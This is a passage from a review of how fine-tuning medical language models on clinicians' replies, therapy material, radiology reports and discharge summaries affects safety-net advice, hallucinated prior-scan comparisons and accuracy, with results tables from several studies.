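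These causes need different remedies. If a patient's message mentions an allergy, the model can in principle learn to choose another drug only for patients with that allergy. But if a provider departs from the guideline out of preference, nothing in the message marks the choice as an exception, and more such examples would only reinforce it. A single reply isn't enough to tell how often either happened.

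Recent transcripts can also contain knowledge that a generalist model lacks. The real doctor asked a patient with COVID-19 when the symptoms had started, to find out whether the antiviral Paxlovid was an option. ChatGPT didn't mention Paxlovid, probably because its training data ended in September 2021 and the drug became available that December. But this advantage is temporary. Liu and colleagues point out that a model trained on old replies will keep following an old guideline until someone retrains it on enough text that reflects the new one.

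For the suspected bladder infection, CLAIR-Short recommended a urine test and added a copied sentence, "I have placed an order for this", although the model could not order anything. Its reply ranked third out of 70, while the real provider's reply to the same message ranked 55th. CLAIR-Short's reply may deserve that rank as a draft, because a physician could place the order and then send the message. If the clinic sent it automatically, the patient would arrive at the laboratory and find no order.

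Liu and colleagues report finding no hallucinations in the generated replies. That may be true of the medical content, but the sentence saying a test had been ordered was false unless somebody had ordered it. The block-stacking example has the same problem. Providers could write that sentence because they could order the test, but the model learned only to write it. Raters who see only the text of the drafts are unlikely to catch this error and may even reward it, since a test already ordered is more helpful than advice to get one.

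CLAIR-Short also improved on some of the providers' replies. One provider had recommended 6 to 9 mg of melatonin to a patient who couldn't sleep, which a reviewer thought was high. CLAIR-Short's reply gave a dose of 3 to 5 mg and included more detailed questions about the sleep problem. Training on thousands of providers may have averaged out one provider's unusual preference, although a single example can't confirm this. For the patient with a lingering cough, the model's reply included questions about shortness of breath, chest pain, dizziness and weakness, which the reviewers considered "worthwhile questions to ask". The model probably learned to include such questions from the transcripts, because providers at Vanderbilt often asked them before settling on a plan.

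### Safety-net advice before and after training

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, made the comparison that the CLAIR study lacks. They trained three small models, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Aloe-8B (a healthcare version of Llama3-8B), on about 144,000 patient-portal conversations from an academic hospital in the eastern United States. All three could already act as assistants before this training. In both training and use, the prompt included a summary of the patient's chart, with current problems, recent visits and medicines. This should have reduced the problem of hidden context without removing it.

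The team worked with primary care physicians and nurses to define eight themes that a reply can contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and contingency planning (called safety-net advice here). A fine-tuned language model then labelled every sentence by theme. The table gives the share of replies that contained each theme, with model figures averaged over the three models and three sets of test messages. "Themes in prompt" means the untuned models received a short description of all eight themes. The last column shows the effect of DPO after SFT.

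| Content | Clinicians, sent replies only | Clinicians, all three test sets | Untuned models | Themes in prompt | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-net advice | 3% | 22% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 25% |
| Questions about symptoms | 5% | 36% | 2% | 26% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 2% | 30% | 5% | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 34% | 89% | 94% | 23% | 28% |
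| Medical plan | 27% | 19% | 82% | 79% | 26% | 31% |
| Empathy | 81% | 85% | 94% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

SFT reduced safety-net advice from 18% of drafts to 2%, compared with the clinicians' average of 22%. The separate figures for the three test sets suggest that this gap does not mean the models failed to learn something the clinicians did regularly.

Only one of the sets consists of replies that clinicians had actually sent to patients, and 3% of those contained safety-net advice. For another set, nurses replied to real messages for the study by filling in a form that asked what they would include if they had unlimited time, with a separate box for each theme. Of their replies, 7% contained safety-net advice. For the remaining set, a physician with more than 15 years of experience filled in the same form for semi-synthetic messages, which a language model had written from a few real ones.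 Safety-net advice appeared in 56% of these replies, and this set accounts for most of the 22%.

The training replies were also ones that clinicians had sent in ordinary work, so 3% is the best available estimate of how often they contained safety-net advice. At that rate, a model that copies the replies accurately will almost never give such advice. SFT replaced the habits of a general assistant with those of busy clinicians. This can explain the loss without the mechanism described earlier, in which low-temperature decoding removes a habit that a sizeable minority of experts have.

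It is less clear whether the clinicians were wrong to leave out contingency plans. Some of the clinicians Seegmiller and colleagues consulted thought that these plans burdened patients more than they helped. Clinicians may also give such advice by telephone or rely on patients to write again. An assistant that patients use without a clinician can't assume that either will happen, so the fall from 18% to 2% would make it less safe. The risk is smaller when a clinician checks the draft before sending it, but it remains, because deleting an unnecessary warning is probably easier than noticing a missing one.

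These percentages are estimates. The model that labelled the sentences had an F1 score of 0.67 for safety-net advice on a test of only 50 sentences covering all the themes. The labels also show only whether a reply contained a warning, not whether the warning was right for the patient.

The figures for questions about symptoms are harder to interpret. They appeared in 5% of the clinicians' sent replies and in 2% of drafts both before and after SFT, so the training seems to have changed nothing. But the appendix also gives an F1 score for how well the drafts matched the clinicians in asking such questions. On the semi-synthetic messages it rose from 0.17 before SFT to 0.38 after it. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 79% of their replies there. If a share P of the drafts asked about symptoms, the highest possible F1 score, reached when every one of those drafts matched a clinician's reply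 that also asked, would be

F1 = 2P / (0.79 + P)

P must be at least 18% to reach 0.38. If the scoring counted each reply once, that is hard to reconcile with 2% across all three sets, unless the average gave the semi-synthetic set much less weight than the clinicians' average did. SFT may therefore have taught the models to ask more questions when a message clearly called for them, and the 2% figure is weak evidence.

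SFT also removed content that the clinicians may not have wanted. The untuned models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a plan for tests or treatment in 82%. After SFT, these figures fell to 23% and 26%, compared with 38% and 27% in the clinicians' sent replies. The clinicians preferred to gather information or arrange an appointment before committing themselves in writing. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that the untuned models' frequent assessments and plans could encourage overdiagnosis and overtreatment, and that long drafts take time to read. SFT made the models less likely to diagnose too readily, but also less likely to tell patients what to watch for.

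### How much a clinician would have to edit

Seegmiller and colleagues' main measure estimates how much editing a draft would need. A judge model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The edit-F1 score combines the two and, by the researchers' interpretation, a score of 0.25 means 25% less editing. On replies that clinicians had sent, the results were as follows:

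| Method | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned models | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Themes in prompt | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Five similar past exchanges in prompt | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| SFT | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

SFT had the best combined score, but all of its gain came from precision. Recall fell by more than a third, so after training on clinicians' replies, the models wrote drafts that contained less of what clinicians had actually written to these patients. The same happened on the other two test sets. The drafts improved mainly because there was less in them to delete. Putting five similar past exchanges in the prompt did almost as well without any training, and recall didn't fall, although it varied a lot between the three models.

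A match also doesn't show whether the draft contains the right medical advice. In one of the researchers' examples, a sentence of sympathy about the patient's nausea counts as a match for one about new symptoms. The clinicians agreed that they wouldn't rewrite the sentence, so the match is fair as a measure of editing.

None of the scores is high, partly because clinicians reply differently to the same message. One physician and two nurses each answered 40 of the semi-synthetic messages. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one person's reply as a draft for another, the average edit-F1 score was only 0.24. Replying to a patient whose allergy medicine wasn't working, one clinician expressed sympathy and asked what the patient had tried. Another asked several questions, including about fever and shortness of breath, and told the patient to call the triage nurses if things got worse.

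The clinicians disagreed about safety-net advice in particular. All three never gave it for the same message, and for 47% of messages none of them did. For the remaining 53%, whether the patient got a warning depended on who answered. A single model trained on everybody's replies can't reproduce such differences unless its input identifies the clinician it is drafting for, and Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt models to individual clinicians. That would save editing, but a model adapted to a clinician who never writes warnings would never draft any for that clinician's patients.

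Given the score of 0.24, the best drafts were also about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's would have been. The best model trained with DPO reached 0.25. On the semi-synthetic messages, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached the same score with a plain prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.26 with the themes in its prompt. Neither was trained on the hospital's replies. A small model that runs on the hospital's own computers is still better for privacy, which is one reason both this team and Liu's trained open models.

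In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Timothy Burdick, a physician and one of Seegmiller's co-authors, says that physicians he works with report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But if they have to edit 75% of a message, he says, writing it from scratch may be quicker, and he guesses that the share needs to fall below 30% before there is a substantial benefit. An edit-F1 score of 0.25 corresponds roughly to the 75% case, so by his estimate even the best drafts in the study would save little time on many messages.

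### Putting the missing advice back

The last column of the first table in this comparison comes from TADPOLE, a method from Seegmiller and colleagues. After SFT, the models wrote replies, and a larger general assistant, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, edited them. For each theme, it produced one version with more of that content and one with less. For their main results, Seegmiller and colleagues used DPO to train the model to prefer the version with more, using 8,000 pairs in total.

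The method restored safety-net advice, which rose from 2% of drafts to 25%, and raised questions about symptoms from 2% to 29%. Medical assessments stayed at 28%, far below the untuned models' 89%. Describing the themes in the prompt instead raised the number of questions but left assessments at 94% and safety-net advice at 18%.

The clinicians helped define what a good reply in these pairs should contain, but they didn't write or rank the pairs, and a generalist model supplied the added warnings. The result is evidence that a team can recover what SFT on transcripts removed, but the recovered material didn't come from the transcripts.

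On the nurses' replies, the edit-F1 score was 0.14 after SFT alone. It stayed at 0.14 when the team paired richer versions with poorer ones, but fell to 0.10 when they paired richer versions with the unedited replies. Pairing with the unedited replies may have taught the model to add text whether or not the message called for it.

DPO scored slightly lower than SFT when the standard was the replies that clinicians had sent (0.14 versus 0.15 for content, 0.59 versus 0.62 for themes). This was predictable, because 97% of those replies contain no safety-net advice, so nearly every warning that DPO added counts as text to delete. DPO scored higher than SFT on the semi-synthetic messages, where the physician had filled in a box for each theme (0.20 versus 0.18 for content, 0.58 versus 0.50 for themes). Which method seems better therefore depends on whether the standard is what clinicians send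 or what one of them would write with unlimited time, and neither standard measures patient outcomes.

### Therabot's early versions

The best-known account of a model learning the wrong things from therapists comes from the developers of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist who leads the project, describes its history in Pushkin's podcast interview *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025). The team started in 2019 and trained the chatbot's first version on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums, because research on cancer survivors had found that such forums can improve people's mental health.

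When a tester told this version that they were depressed and asked what to do, it answered, in Jacobson's paraphrase, that it was depressed too, could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. People on these forums often respond to distress by describing their own. This can comfort two people, because each knows that someone else has felt the same, but it is dangerous when a chatbot does it in the role of therapist.

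The team then trained a second version on thousands of psychotherapy training videos, in which therapists worked with real patients or actors. This version replied "mm-hmm" to the same opening message. If the tester kept going, it often traced the problem to the user's mother or parents within about five turns, though nobody had mentioned them. The team's clinicians judged about one in ten of its responses acceptable.

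Therapists use such videos to learn their profession, but Jacobson's explanation is that they were the wrong data for a text chatbot. A therapist's "mm-hmm" invites the patient to continue when it comes with a nod and an attentive face, but it doesn't help the patient when typed on a screen. It was probably also among the most common things that therapists in the videos said, so a model trained on them would be likely to give it as a reply to almost any opening.

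The remarks about parents may have a different cause. A therapist who makes such an interpretation has usually heard something from the patient that supports it, perhaps in an earlier session. A model that learns the interpretation without that history will offer it to anyone, as the blood-test model offered reassurance. Alternatively, the therapists in the videos may have been too quick to blame parents. The Daily Beast's *Chatbots Are Taking Over the World of Therapy* describes the remarks as bad habits picked up from therapists. Only the original sessions could show which explanation is right.

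For its third attempt, the team wrote the conversations itself. Members read treatment manuals that researchers had tested in randomised trials, picked out the techniques that would work in a chat, and wrote both the patient's and the therapist's sides. Another member reviewed each dialogue before it went into the training data. In Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), Jacobson says the work took over 100 people more than 100,000 hours. About six months before the release of ChatGPT, the team judged roughly nine in ten of the model's responses to be what it wanted.

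This third version also learned from demonstrations, so Therabot's history isn't evidence against supervised fine-tuning or learning from experts. The writers knew they were writing for an app, so they could leave out whatever depended on meeting in person and depart from normal practice where it didn't suit the app. A psychologist may spend three to six hours on assessment before starting treatment, but Jacobson says that users found it unacceptable to answer many questions and get nothing back. Therabot therefore starts working on a problem early.

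The team then spent about two years looking for dangerous responses. An earlier version, for example, would help a user lose weight without considering that they might have an eating disorder. Whenever the team found such a failure, it wrote new training examples to correct it. This resembles the remedy discussed earlier, in which experts respond to situations the model itself has reached.

The account is limited as evidence about training data. Jacobson was recalling a few striking replies, and the proportions of one in ten and nine in ten are the team's judgments of its own product. Language models also improved considerably between 2019 and 2022, so if the team changed the underlying model, some of the improvement would have come from that. The account includes no comparison with an untuned model. Jacobson argues that a general model asked to act as a therapist draws on fiction and bad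 advice from the internet as well as on good sources, which is plausible but doesn't replace a comparison. The account does establish that this kind of failure can happen, since a team with clinical expertise trained a model on respectable professional material and its own clinicians rejected most of the output. It doesn't show how often to expect this, or whether a current assistant trained on the same videos would behave the same way.

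Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested the finished chatbot, Therabot, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental health research, 106 got access to Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms among Therabot's users fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns related to eating disorders fell by 19%.

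The trial supports the claim that a chatbot trained on purpose-written expert dialogues can help people, at least compared with waiting. It doesn't show that the dialogues caused the benefit, because no group used a general assistant or the version trained on videos. Staff also supervised the conversations closely, and Jacobson read every message during the first half of the trial, usually within an hour. When some users described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections, Therabot gave them medical advice instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team hadn't wanted Therabot to give it and contacted those users to recommend seeing a physician.

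Purpose-written dialogues are expensive, and some developers are looking for a cheaper way to use real sessions. SonderMind (2026), a therapy company, says that instead of training on transcripts, it reduces each session to the structure of the exchange and the therapist's techniques, and discards the details of the patient's life. The company presents this mainly as a way to protect privacy. It might also remove remarks that made sense only because of what the therapist knew about that patient, but it wouldn't correct a technique that was wrong for a chat.

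## Models trained on radiology reports and discharge summaries

Only the original therapy sessions could show where Therabot's remarks about parents came from. Chest X-ray reports are easier to investigate because the harmful sentences explicitly refer to something missing from the model's input. Radiologists compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and write down what has changed, but developers have often trained models on the reports without the earlier images. Like the blood-test model, which reported results it hadn't been given, the resulting models report changes since scans that weren't in their input.

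### Invented comparisons

Most of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 reports from a Boston hospital. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the reports for 18 words that radiologists use in comparisons, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports. The true share of reports with comparisons is probably lower, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine", which don't require an earlier scan.

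One of these reports describes a patient with broken wires in the breastbone from an earlier operation. Four of its five sentences compare the current images with earlier ones. A cloudy area at the base of the right lung, which the radiologist attributes to pneumonia, has increased, while the wires, the rest of the lungs and the slightly enlarged heart are unchanged. Only the last sentence, which rules out fluid or air around the lungs, could come from the current images alone. A model given only those images can learn to recognise the wires, the cloudy area and the large heart. It can't learn to tell how long they have been there, but SFT still raises the probability that it will write "unchanged".

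Ramesh and colleagues also show a report that a model trained on such reports generated for another patient, who had a catheter in a neck vein. It described various monitoring devices as "removed" and the outline of the heart as "stable", though the model had no basis for either claim. Such statements can mislead the next doctor and crowd out useful ones. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that a report calling the heart's size unchanged doesn't show whether the heart is abnormal.

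Models make comparisons with earlier scans about as often as the radiologists they learned from. For *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Microsoft's chest X-ray model without earlier scans, earlier reports or the section of the current report that names the scan used for comparison. About 76% of its reports still mentioned a comparison, as did about 75% of the reports in the dataset.

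The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *CheXTemporal* (2026), Prakash, Gao and colleagues note that many models still learn from single X-rays and their reports. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tested two such models, a baseline and a new one, on 22 examinations from outside their training data. The baseline made unsupported comparisons in 20 reports and the new model in 9. For one patient in the main test set, the new model wrote "Hilar contours are stable", almost exactly as the radiologist had. That match raises a word-overlap score, although only the radiologist had an earlier scan to compare.

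### Removing comparisons from the training reports

Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons before training. They picked 103 reports that covered the usual ways of making a comparison, rewrote them without the comparisons, and used these examples to develop two editing methods. In one, a classifier flagged sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a small language model called GILBERT labeled each word as one to keep or delete. GILBERT's edits were closer to the manual ones (an F1 score of 0.84 versus 0.56) and cost less, so the team ran it on the whole collection. The number of comparison keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

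Deleting words left some sentences without a verb. It also can't repair a sentence like "heart size is stable", where the reader needs to know the size. For the test set, a radiologist and two medical students rewrote such sentences by hand.

The team then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that selects existing text instead of writing its own. Given an X-ray, it finds the report, or the one to three sentences, that best match the image. Training on the cleaned reports slightly improved every score in all four configurations. The best BERTScore rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351, a relative gain of 2.6%, though the paper reports it as absolute. The best RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings in two reports, rose from 0.108 to 0.111.

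Gains this small are hard to interpret. The reference reports contained no comparisons, so a system that stopped making comparisons would resemble them more even if it read X-rays no better. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) shows that a generated report's score can depend on how the reference is written, even if the clinical findings are identical. Ramesh and colleagues say that the retrained system invented far fewer comparisons, but they give examples rather than a count. For the patient with the catheter, the retrained system no longer mentioned removed devices or a stable heart, but it described a feeding tube that doesn't appear in the reference.

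### Preference pairs made from the same reports

Banerjee and colleagues instead used DPO on a model that took in both images and text. They had built it on Llama 2 Chat 7B, which was already an assistant. They had also trained it on MIMIC-CXR reports, so it was inventing comparisons before their experiment began.

The team made the preference pairs from 20,000 training reports containing the letters "compar". GPT-4 sorted every line by how much it depended on an earlier scan. It left lines without comparisons unchanged and rewrote lines that combined a comparison with a description of the current scan, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The team deleted lines that only made a comparison, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". The edited report became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. After discarding failures, the team had 19,806 pairs.

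Many lines are the same in both reports of a pair, and the researchers worried that ordinary DPO would penalise correct lines in the rejected report. They therefore also tried a weighted version, which replaces the log-probability of a whole report with

f(π, y, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt with its X-ray and yᵢ is one line of the report. The weight wᵢ is 1 for lines that GPT-4 rewrote or marked for deletion, 1 for the rewritten versions, and γ for all other lines. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores every line without a comparison.

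They compared these versions with SFT on the edited reports alone. The first three result columns cover 1,383 test examinations. For the last column, a radiologist or radiology resident rated 33 reports from each model without knowing which model had written them. RadCliQ is an automatic score designed to reflect radiologists' judgment.

| Model | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | RadCliQ against edited references (lower is better) | Reports with a major error |
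|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 1.34 | 52% | 1.38 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 1.00 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27% | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 21% | 1.36 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25% | 1.32 | 70% |

DPO cut the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The version that cut them most also made major errors in the most reports, 28 of 33, compared with 21 before fine-tuning. That version used a middle value of γ, and it is unclear why this would do more damage than either extreme, so some of this may be chance.

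SFT hardly changed the number of comparisons but gave by far the best automatic scores for clinical accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that reports with comparisons tend to describe difficult cases, which are good training material. But the experts saw almost no improvement, finding major errors in 20 of 33 reports instead of 21. The study did not train a version on the same reports without the edits, so the better scores may have come from the extra training rather than the edits.

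### Why the two studies disagree

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data can't remove invented comparisons and that the DPO loss is necessary, while Ramesh and colleagues recommend cleaning the data. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Only Banerjee and colleagues counted the invented comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues measured how closely the output resembled cleaned references, and training on cleaned reports improved results on that kind of measure in both studies.

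The edited reports still contained many comparisons, so the team's count doesn't show that cleaning fails. The team had chosen reports because they contained comparisons. GPT-4's editing reduced the lines with a comparison by about 60%, from 58,512 to 23,169, but that still left 1.17 per report. This was close to the 1.34 per report that the model was writing before SFT, and after SFT it wrote 1.28.

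DPO brought the number far below 1.17 because it reinforces the difference within each pair, which here was mainly that the preferred report had fewer comparisons. The method can therefore push a model beyond its preferred examples, which helps when the editing is imperfect.

The systems also differ in that CXR-RePaiR can't output a comparison missing from the text it selects from, while a model that writes word by word can keep making comparisons if it has already learned how.

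Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) later showed in *LLM-RG4* that ordinary training does work if the cleaning is thorough. They had Llama 3 70B rewrite MIMIC-CXR reports for up to three rounds, while a smaller model checked for remaining unsupportable content. They discarded a report if the rewriting changed its diagnoses. After cleaning, only 0.3% of the training reports meant for a single image with no earlier examination still contained a comparison. They then trained a model built on the assistant Vicuna 7B, using a form of SFT that gives extra weight to sentences about abnormalities. For single images, 1.5% of its reports contained something the input couldn't support, such as a comparison or an earlier procedure, compared with between 55% and 92% for six other open models.

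Those models differ in design as well as data, and the same checker guided the cleaning and scored the results. But CXRMate, an existing model with a different design, also fell to about 1% when Wang and colleagues retrained it on the cleaned reports. *RA-RRG* (2025) found a similar result with a model that learns from phrases with comparisons filtered out. The word "prior" appeared in 1% of that model's reports, compared with 8% and 24% for two models trained on sentences that mention earlier studies.

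Developers can also intervene after training. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a model's internal activations while it wrote. The model's score for invented comparisons fell from 0.237 to 0.189, a much smaller reduction than thorough cleaning achieved.

### Supplying the earlier scan

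Removing comparisons with earlier scans from the training reports also removes information doctors need, such as whether a shadow on the lung has grown. The alternative is to keep the comparisons and give the model the information the radiologist had. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) lists more than a dozen systems that take earlier images, earlier reports or both as input.

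Bannur and colleagues tested MAIRA-2, one of these models, on 2,181 examinations that had an earlier scan. The radiologists had made a comparison in 92% of those reports. In the table, "earlier record" means the previous image and report, plus the section of the current report that names the scan used for comparison.

| Earlier record in training | Earlier record in use | Reports that mention a comparison | Accuracy on 14 findings (F1, out of 100) |
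|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 86% | 43.7 |
| No | No | 76% | 39.3 |
| Yes | No | 39% | 35.8 |

Training with the earlier record halved the comparisons the model invented when it was later used without that record, because it had learned that comparisons depend on it. But when the record was missing, the model was also less accurate than the version trained without one. A hospital that can't always retrieve old scans would have to weigh fewer invented comparisons against lower accuracy.

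When Bannur and colleagues withheld the earlier image and report but left in the section that names the comparison scan, 73% of the model's reports still contained a comparison. The researchers suspect that this section determines whether the model mentions a change, and that the model needs the earlier image to describe the change correctly.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, found the same partial improvement with MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google. They trained one version on single images and another with up to two earlier examinations and other clinical information, then tested both without the added information. Training with it reduced the share of reports with invented comparisons from 22.9% to 10.7% in the findings section and from 43.8% to 25.8% in the overall impression section. The count relied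 on keywords, so it is approximate.

The training data probably explains much of what remained. Kang and colleagues print one report that describes a collapsed lung as "new from prior exam" in a patient who had just had fluid drained from the chest. It matters that the collapse was new, because the procedure may have caused it. But if the dataset lacks the earlier scan, training on this report teaches the model to write "new" without a scan to compare against. Wang and colleagues found comparisons in 40% of the original training reports for which they had only a single image and no earlier examination.

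They therefore combined the two remedies, rewriting the reports to keep comparisons only if the model would receive the earlier report. This nearly eliminated comparisons with scans the model never saw. Across four combinations of inputs, between 0.2% and 2.1% of the model's reports contained unsupportable content.

It doesn't ensure that the stated change is correct. In Wang and colleagues' own example, the radiologist noted that a cloudy area had shrunk. The model had the earlier report but not the earlier image, and it didn't mention the improvement. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which models received a series of scans from one patient. MedGemma 1.5 described the course of the disease correctly in 59% of cases when the scans were in the right order and in 24% when the order was reversed. It may have assumed a typical course instead of reading the images. CheXthought-VLM,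 a model developed alongside a dataset of clinicians' step-by-step reasoning, scored 95% and 87%, so expert data may help if it records how the expert compared the scans. *MEDIC-AD* (2026) reports that models also often mistake a difference in overall contrast between two images for worsening disease.

### Unsupported facts in discharge summaries

Summaries for patients leaving hospital have the same gap between what the doctor knew and what the model sees. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) paired doctors' summaries with the section of the notes that describes the hospital stay. Two sixth-year medical students marked everything in 100 summaries that this section didn't support. They found 286 unsupported facts, almost three per summary, and 15 of them contradicted the notes. The rest were mostly additions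 such as a diagnosis, a time or a single descriptive word. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that these additions usually aren't errors, since the doctor may have known them from elsewhere.

They removed or replaced the marked facts by hand, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B, which had only been pretrained, on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4, a generalist model, with either five of the summaries or none in its prompt. The same two students checked 20 new summaries from each version without knowing which model had written them.

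| Model | Unsupported facts per summary | Key facts missing per summary | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on originals | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, trained on cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five originals in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned summaries in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Training on cleaned summaries reduced Llama's unsupported facts by 40% without losing key information. In one example, synthetic notes mentioned that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. After training on the original summaries, the model wrote "increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day", a made-up dose. Doctors often change doses at discharge, so the sentence is typical of their summaries. After training on the cleaned summaries, the model's output instead included advice to continue the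 usual medicines. Both versions wrongly included an instruction to keep taking antibiotics at home.

The numbers are uncertain because the test used only 20 summaries and the count varied widely between them. If the two sets of Llama summaries were independent samples, the difference would be only about one and a half standard errors. Cleaning also takes a lot of work. Each student spent 30 hours marking the 100 originals, and they agreed on only about half of the marks before discussion.

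GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, and it missed the fewest key facts without examples. The study didn't test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning made that model worse. Still, the doctors' summaries were a poor standard to aim for. LED-large, an older summarisation model, came closest to their wording after training on about 80,000 of them. The students rated summaries from a version of LED-large trained on about 21,000 doctors' summaries as similar in quality to the doctors' and worse than GPT-4's on all five criteria.

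The students checked facts against only one section of the notes, so some of the 286 may have had support elsewhere in the record. Hegselmann and colleagues released a second dataset that includes all the earlier sections, but didn't use it in this experiment. A fuller record would probably help less here than an earlier scan does in radiology. Dua and colleagues broke discharge summaries into single facts and found that earlier notes from the stay supported fewer than one in five of them.

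### Evidence about cause, and about advice

Two of the experiments here isolate the cause much better than the work on clinic and therapy assistants, which changed in many ways at once during training. Bannur and colleagues trained a model with and without the patient's earlier record, then tested both versions without it. The version trained with the record invented half as many comparisons. Hegselmann and colleagues kept the same 100 cases and changed only the marked facts. Together these experiments are strong evidence that training on statements the input doesn't support causes a model to write unsupported statements, although the discharge result needs a larger test. This may not be the only cause, since Llama 2 still added 1.55 unsupported facts per summary after training on cleaned text.

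This evidence applies to statements of fact that somebody can check against the input, such as a reference to an earlier scan. Advice such as "No testing needed right now" may be consistent with everything in a patient's chart and still be unwise. The students' instructions allowed general medical advice without support in the notes, so their counts don't show whether the advice suited the patient.

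Marking and deleting sentences also can't correct an omission. Llama 2 left out nearly four key facts per summary whichever version it was trained on. If a clinician's reply contains no safety-net advice, an annotator has no sentence to mark, and the cleaned reply will lack the advice too.

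## Specialised models compared with the general models they came from

The experiments on X-ray reports and discharge summaries involved only a few models. Comparisons of publicly released medical models are much larger, because anyone can download such a model and its general counterpart and give both the same questions. In studies from 2024 and 2025, the medical models usually did no better than the general ones and often did worse. In a larger study from 2026, newer medical models mostly did better than their general counterparts. But developers trained these medical models mainly on research papers, guidelines and exam questions, and seldom on expert transcripts.

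### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) paired seven medical language models with their base models, which differed from them only in lacking the medical training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten medical models and to questions about hospital notes.

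The first tests were 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, most in the style of exams. The researchers picked the best of 11 question layouts for each model. When the prompt contained three worked examples, they picked the best of 110 combinations of layout and examples. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, and counted a tie whenever the interval included zero.

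| Medical model | Base model | Medical training data | Wins, ties, losses without examples | Wins, ties, losses with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct (assistant) | Undisclosed | 1, 9, 3 | 4, 9, 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B (only pretrained) | Guidelines, papers | 0, 8, 5 | 0, 9, 4 |
| Clinical Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B (only pretrained) | ChatGPT conversations, papers, exam questions | 3, 7, 1 | 0, 7, 4 |
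| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B (only pretrained) | Undisclosed | 0, 6, 7 | 1, 8, 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B (only pretrained) | Guidelines, papers | 0, 9, 4 | 0, 3, 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 (assistant) | Papers | 4, 9, 0 | 6, 7, 0 |
| BioMedGPT-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat (assistant) | Papers | 0, 2, 11 | 0, 1, 12 |

(Clinical Camel has only 11 results because it had already trained on questions from one exam that appears in two versions.)

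Without examples, only two of the seven, Clinical Camel and BioMistral, won more often than they lost. Only BioMistral did so both with and without examples, and its scores were low in absolute terms. Jeong and colleagues point out that nearly all of these medical models were trained mainly on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and that general models have often been trained on those papers already.

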